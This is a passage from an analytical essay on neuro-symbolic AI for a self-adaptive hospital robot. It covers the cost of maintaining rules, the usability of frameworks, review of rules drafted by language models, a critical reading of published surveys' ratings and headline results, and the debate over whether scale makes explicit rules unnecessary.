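These energy figures leave out the work of maintaining the rules. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* describes how a minor change can force revisions across many connected rules, and tracking them becomes a bottleneck for experts. The number of pairs that could conflict grows from 190 with 20 rules to 124,750 with 500. A solver can search for the conflicts, but a person has to decide which rule should take priority. If a fire-safety rule requires the robot to clear the corridor quickly and the wet-floor rule requires it to go slowly, logic alone can't determine what it should do in a fire on a wet floor.

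To limit the problem, that Potsdam paper proposes grouping rules by the goals they serve and recording where each rule came from. A revision would then affect one group instead of the whole rule base. This should help with rules that serve a single goal, but the fire and wet-floor rules serve different goals and still both apply in the same corridor.

The frameworks add programming work. In Sinha and colleagues' comparison, a DeepProbLog user had to write from scratch the code that turns raw data into logical queries. For the task with lists of numbers, the user also had to define a query for each combination of a property of the first list, a property of the second and a relation between them. With two options for each, this took eight queries, and a third property for each list would raise the number to 18. Scallop needed only one general rule, but the user had to connect it to the networks'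 outputs by hand.

DomiKnowS has built-in components for reading data and can train each symbol on its own labels, which helps against reasoning shortcuts. However, developers have to describe every concept and possible query in a graph, and the framework depends on Gurobi, a commercial solver. A hospital that chose DomiKnowS for its better handling of symbols would also have to accept slower training.

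The choice of tools is also narrower than the number of frameworks suggests. Ferrante and colleagues found 41 open-source frameworks, 19 of them for general use. Only nine of those had documentation good enough for an outside developer to install them and run an example. They also want better debugging tools, which matter a great deal when a wrong decision could come from the network, the rule or the code between them.

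### Whether language models reduce the work

Language models can already write much of this material. DomiKnowS, for example, has an interface where a user describes a problem in ordinary language and a model proposes concepts and relations. The two refine these together, and then the model writes the constraints, so the user doesn't have to learn the framework's notation. But Ferrante and colleagues stress that generated rules are only candidates that someone or something still has to validate, and that automatic checks miss many errors of meaning.

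Drafting rules with a model can increase the total work. An engineer who writes three rules a day reviews them while writing. If a model drafts 100 rules a day and an expert needs ten minutes to review each, the review takes almost 17 hours. Ryanair's refund policy alone took several hours to correct. A self-adaptive system could produce proposals faster than a hospital could hire people to review them.

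Language models probably reduce the work of writing rules and shift much of the remaining work to review. How much work they save overall is still unclear. Ferrante and colleagues call for benchmarks that measure developers' effort as well as speed and accuracy. Such benchmarks would need to count the hours spent on review and later corrections.

Better presentation could make those hours more productive. Reviewers of access rules did far better when they could read a summary of what each set of rules allowed. For a changed speed rule, a solver could list situations where the old and new versions give different speeds. The expert could then judge specific cases, such as a fast run past a patient's bed, instead of a page of formulas.

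## How well the published reviews support the claimed benefits

Reviews of neuro-symbolic AI are mostly favourable, and an engineer choosing a design for the hospital robot will probably start with one. How well these reviews support the claimed benefits depends on what the reviewers counted, who assigned the ratings, and whether anyone measured verification or adaptation. Those two need to be measured directly because a system can be accurate and easy to explain without being able to change itself safely.

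### A ranking without a shared test

Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*, compared eight ways of combining networks and rules. They concluded that fibring, in which a symbolic coordinator steers several networks, "consistently outperforms its counterparts across all evaluation metrics". They ran no experiments. They rated each architecture high, medium or low based on their reading of the literature, and gave only a general description of what each rating meant.

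In the version that a journal accepted in 2026, Bougzime and colleagues made the method more explicit. They use seven criteria: generalisation, scalability, data efficiency, reasoning, robustness, transferability and interpretability. Each has three yes-or-no questions. For interpretability, these are whether the architecture is transparent, can justify its decisions, and allows someone to trace them. Three yeses make a "High" rating, two "Medium", one "Low–Medium" and none "Low". Adding up the answers gives these totals:

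| Architecture | "Yes" answers out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic coordinator over several networks (fibring) | 21 |
| Network that turns symbols into other symbols | 17 |
| Symbolic program that calls a network | 14 |
| Network and reasoner that exchange results | 14 |
| Symbolic program that labels the training data | 13 |
| Rules built into neurons | 12 |
| Rules as training penalties | 10 |
| Network that calls a solver | 9 |

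Each "yes" in the tables cites one publication, so readers can check the evidence. Eight of the 21 citations for fibring are to papers on mixture-of-experts models, large networks in which a router sends each input to a few specialised parts. Bougzime and colleagues described a "symbolic mediator" in one such model, Mixtral, in their preprint. They write in the accepted version that Mixtral's router is purely neural and that such models are "not neuro-symbolic by default", but the tables still cite papers on these models. Another six citations are to general surveys of multi-agent systems.

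Fibring's first place depends on the eight mixture-of-experts citations. Without them, it would have 13 yeses and fall behind three other architectures. That wouldn't be a fair recount, because the other columns may contain weak citations too, and a weak citation doesn't prove that an architecture lacks the property.

All eight architectures are rated "High" for interpretability, so the ratings can't help anyone choose between them. Even networks trained with penalties for breaking rules get "High", although the finished networks contain no readable rules.

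None of the 21 questions covers whether engineers can prove anything about the system. Two come close to covering adaptation: whether an architecture can take in new data without complete retraining, and whether it keeps working as conditions change. The arrangement closest to the hospital robot is a symbolic program that calls a neural network. Its "yes" on new data is supported by a citation to the AlphaGo paper, which describes a system that plays a game with fixed rules.

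### How the claim changed

A conference version, *Evaluating Neuro-Symbolic AI Architectures* (2025), already had the words "Qualitative Benchmark" in its title, but the journal's reviewers still objected to the claim. *Response to reviewers' comments* quotes one as writing that the evaluation "reads as subjective opinion rather than reproducible analysis". Another considered "consistently outperforms" too strong for a result based only on qualitative scoring. Bougzime and colleagues replied by explaining their yes-or-no questions and promising more careful wording.

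In the revised manuscript, Bougzime and colleagues kept "consistently outperforms" but applied it to "qualitative, literature-grounded" criteria. Robin Manhaeve, one of the creators of DeepProbLog, then pointed out in a signed review that the tables still rested largely on expert judgement. He asked for wording that readers would not mistake for a definitive ranking. In the accepted version, fibring only "appears particularly well balanced", and the comparison is described as "indicative". Bougzime and colleagues make the same distinction in their cover letter.

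Some of the ratings also changed between the preprint and the accepted version, although nobody had run a common test in the meantime. According to the preprint, training penalties "excel" at transferring knowledge to new tasks and domains, but the accepted tables rate them only Low–Medium. The scalability rating for symbolic programs that call a network fell from medium to low.

The accepted paper is still a useful overview of the possible designs, but it doesn't establish which one works best. It now recommends comparing them on benchmarks with shared protocols.

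### Ratings for auditors

*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses questions closer to the hospital's. It rates architectures on verification (whether someone can prove that the system follows a rule), traceability (whether someone can reconstruct how it reached a decision) and correction (whether someone can fix its behaviour without retraining everything).

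They searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and January 2026. The search returned 195 records. After they removed duplicates, 191 remained, and 150 of those met their criteria. Google Scholar supplied 119 of the 150. To qualify, a paper had to propose or evaluate a neuro-symbolic design for at least one of the three purposes. This is a sensible way to collect methods, but the results are poor evidence of how often such designs fail or whether a purely neural system would have done as well.

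Guo and colleagues divide the designs into five families:

| Family | Verification | Traceability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that passes symbols to a reasoner | Low | High | High |
| Network trained with logical constraints | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Logic programs with neural facts, such as DeepProbLog | Medium | High | Medium |
| Solver guided by a network, such as AlphaGeometry | High | High | Low |
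| Language model with a database of linked facts | Low | High | High |

The reviews support each rating with a short, often good argument rather than a measurement. The hospital robot belongs to the first family, which rates low on verification because nobody can guarantee that the network will recognise a symbol in all conditions. But an auditor can correct a wrong symbol by hand and see how the decision changes. AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, is easier to verify because its solver accepts only valid proofs. It can be harder to correct, because when the solver finds no proof, someone may have to retrain the network that suggests the steps.

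No family rates high on all three, and the only one that is easy to verify is hard to correct. A self-adaptive system needs both verification and correction. Correction also differs somewhat from adaptation, because in most of the examples a person edits the rule, the symbol or the database. The ratings provide little evidence about what happens when the system proposes the edit itself.

### Following headline results to their sources

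In the survey's most striking result, Guo and colleagues report that Prenosil and others (2025) combined GPT-4 with Plato-3, a rule-based expert system, to extract data from PET/CT reports. The combination reached an F1 score of 1.00 for study inclusion, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4 alone. Guo and colleagues describe this as the "elimination of extraction errors".

With P for the share of selected cases that are right and R for the share of right cases selected, the score is

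F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 1.00 means no mistakes on the cases tested, but a score of 0.63 is harder to interpret. GPT-4 might have found every suitable case but been wrong about 54 per cent of those it selected, or it might have selected only suitable cases and missed 54 per cent of them. A stricter check afterwards would help with the first fault but not the second, which needs a better search, because rejecting bad selections can't recover cases that GPT-4 never selected.

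Guo and colleagues don't give the number of reports when they describe the perfect score, and the score means little without it. If a system made no mistakes in 20 independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The figure also covers only one task, which is a favourable one because criteria for including patients in a study are usually already written as rules. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so 0.63 doesn't measure what current models can do alone. The comparison doesn't test adaptation either, such as coping with a hospital that changes its report format halfway through. Yet the survey later cites the same two numbers as evidence that healthcare as a field is moving towards checking outputs as they are produced.

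Other claims in the survey also overstate their sources. Guo and colleagues write that a rise in clinicians' trust from about 67 to 94 per cent "replicates across multiple healthcare studies", but they cite only one study for it. Trust is also a doubtful measure, because a convincing explanation can be wrong. Their text reports that a method called Paths-over-Graph, using GPT-3.5, beat an earlier method using GPT-4 by up to 23.9 per cent, but their summary table presents this as a win over GPT-4. The earlier method, Think-on-Graph, also searches a database of linked facts, so the result shows that a better search can make up for a weaker model, but not that structure matters more than scale.

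The survey's boldest conclusion is that autonomous systems have moved "from probably safe to provably safe", and that they alone achieve high capability in verification, traceability and correction. Among its main examples are three systems whose experiments appeared earlier in connection with planning and shields:

- **Aegis** has "100% safety" in the survey, but that result comes from simulated runs, not from a proof about the whole shield.
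- **SELP** is supposed never to generate unsafe plans, yet the survey itself gives its safety rate on drone tasks as 95.2 per cent.
- **LogicGuard** appears under the heading "From Statistical Confidence to Mathematical Proof", although nobody proves its rules right.

These are real improvements, and two of the three systems include exact checks. But in each case, "provably safe" describes only one component, under a particular model and specification. The survey extends the term to the whole system.

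### Cybersecurity

*Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2025) describes its selection of papers more thoroughly. For the current version, which covers work up to April 2026, the team started with 347 papers, removed 102 duplicates and kept 103 after two further rounds. Two people independently screened a fifth of the papers. Their agreement on which to include had a kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

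Of the 103 publications, 22 describe systems whose neural and symbolic parts learn together or are closely interleaved. Another 55 describe systems with separate parts that interact, such as a language model that calls a planner. The remaining 26 aren't about neuro-symbolic systems. Hakim and colleagues include them for comparison and label them clearly, but a reader who sees "103 publications" in the abstract may assume that all of them provide evidence about neuro-symbolic systems.

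They report that architectures with several agents or structured integration "substantially outperform" single agents in complex scenarios. One example is VulnBot, a team of agents that looks for security holes. It completed 30.3 per cent of its tasks, compared with 9.09 per cent for a baseline. These figures would fit ten and three tasks out of 33. The gain may come from dividing the work among several agents, which doesn't require a symbolic component.

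Hakim and colleagues also propose to rate systems on grounding, alignment with security goals and "instructibility", the quality closest to adaptation. They define instructibility as

I = E_h[Adaptation(Δθ_h, ΔK_h)]

Here h is a piece of feedback from an analyst, Δθ is the resulting change in the network's weights and ΔK is the change in the rules. The formula averages how well the system takes in the feedback. It includes changes to both parts of the system, which an evaluation of self-adaptation would need, but it doesn't specify how to calculate "Adaptation" for a given change. A system called KnowGraph scores 3.1 out of 5. Hakim and colleagues state that such scores reflect their own judgement on a small sample and that the formulas are not a scoring procedure. The high kappa doesn't support these scores, because it concerns only the selection and quality of papers.

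### What counts of papers can show

Some reviews count topics instead of giving ratings. Colelough and Regli (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*, started with 1,428 papers and kept 167, with available code as one criterion. They assigned 63 per cent of these to learning and inference, 28 per cent to explainability and trustworthiness, and only 5 per cent to meta-cognition, which includes a system's ability to monitor and adjust its own reasoning. (A paper could belong to several groups.) These figures measure research effort rather than how well the methods work. But if only about one paper in twenty covers meta-cognition, the literature can't provide much evidence about self-adaptation, however favourable that evidence is.

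The count also depends on what qualifies as neuro-symbolic. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet require symbolic structures with well-defined meanings to take part directly in learning or inference. Guo and colleagues are much less strict. Their table of neuro-symbolic patterns includes SHAP, which estimates after the fact which inputs influenced a network's decision, and a fraud detector that combines three kinds of network. Neither needs explicit rules. Two reviews can therefore reach different conclusions about "neuro-symbolic AI" because they cover different kinds of systems.

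### Where the reviews agree and disagree

The reviews agree most clearly on the problems, including the amount of computation that reasoning requires. Guo and colleagues write that formal verification works for small controllers but not for large language models, and Hakim and colleagues list computing demands among the main barriers to deployment. Marra and colleagues, who summarised discussions at a workshop of the French research organisation CNRS in October 2026, name these demands as one of two major challenges. The other is ensuring that a symbol has the same meaning in the network as in the rules. Guo and colleagues rate their first family low on verification for a closely related reason.

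The reviews also agree that the field lacks common benchmarks. A task-directed survey of 172 papers found that each reinforcement-learning method was tested on its own tasks. If one method raises success from 50 to 70 per cent in a warehouse and another from 80 to 90 per cent on a road, nobody can tell from those results which would help a hospital robot more. Percentages that look comparable may also measure different things. Aegis's 100 per cent is the share of simulated runs without a violation, whereas SELP's 95.2 per cent is the share of plans that follow every instruction.

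Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, recommend benchmarks that supply a machine-readable set of rules with each task. They also want researchers to report how often a system satisfies its constraints, as well as its accuracy. Researchers could then compare shields or correction layers under the same rules. A benchmark for self-adaptation would also have to change the conditions partway through, then record how many harmful changes each system accepted and how long it took to recover.

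The reviews disagree on other questions. Hakim and colleagues find that deeper integration of the neural and symbolic parts often goes with better results. But Guo and colleagues rate designs that keep knowledge separate from the network highest for correction, because people can edit the knowledge there. Both may be right, in which case an engineer has to give up some performance to make a system easier to change.

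The architecture that ranked first in Bougzime and colleagues' comparison is also among the hardest to audit, judging by Guo and colleagues' discussion of multi-agent systems. They point out that a property that holds for each agent may not hold for the group, a problem they call "fundamentally unsolved". A symbolic coordinator could enforce some rules for the whole group, but someone would have to write those rules first.

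How much computation reasoning requires is also disputed. Marra and colleagues reject the blanket claim that symbolic methods can't scale. Exact reasoning can be intractable, but approximate methods sometimes avoid this problem. In protein design, for example, training can handle several thousand interacting amino acids at once. Approving a change may still require stronger guarantees than training does.

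### Do stronger networks make explicit rules unnecessary?

These disagreements reflect an older one about whether AI needs built-in structure at all. In a public debate in Montreal in 2019, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it unrealistic to expect "a monolithic architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning". The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio maintained that step-by-step reasoning was possible within deep learning. Bougzime and colleagues credit this debate with much of the later interest in hybrid systems. Marcus and the computer scientist Vaishak Belle have since argued against relying on scale.

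The opposing view is that hand-built knowledge helps at first but later limits progress. Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems built around human knowledge, for example in chess, Go and speech recognition. On this view, the effort of writing rules about wet floors would be better spent on a larger network and more data.

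This argument is hard to dismiss because language models now write formal proofs and robot programs, tasks that researchers once thought required hand-built structure. But Marra and colleagues point out that the strongest models don't rely on scale alone. Developers already use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers to extend what these models can do and to provide feedback for their training. In AlphaProof, for example, a network proposes steps in a mathematical proof and a proof checker checks whether they are valid.

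This doesn't prove all of Marcus's claims, because calling an external proof checker is different from building rules into a network, which is the focus of much neuro-symbolic research. Marra and colleagues hypothesise that built-in knowledge allows smaller models, less training data and better generalisation. They cite some encouraging results, such as a system that learned the Towers of Hanoi with a few discs and could then handle more. They also concede that academic researchers would struggle to compete with companies that have far more data and computing power, and they see the best opportunities in efficiency, constraints, certification and explanations.

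Whether a self-adaptive system will still need explicit rules as neural networks improve depends largely on whether the rules are there to make it more capable or to make it checkable. If the hospital wants rules only because its network often misses wet floors, a better network may well make them unnecessary. But an inspector would still need a speed limit to read, and a solver would still need a formula to check, after the robot has changed itself. Stronger models could even make explicit rules more attractive, because they can greatly reduce the work of drafting rules and finding proofs. The hospital could then replace the camera network whenever a better one came out, test it on wet and dry floors, and leave the approved speed rule unchanged.
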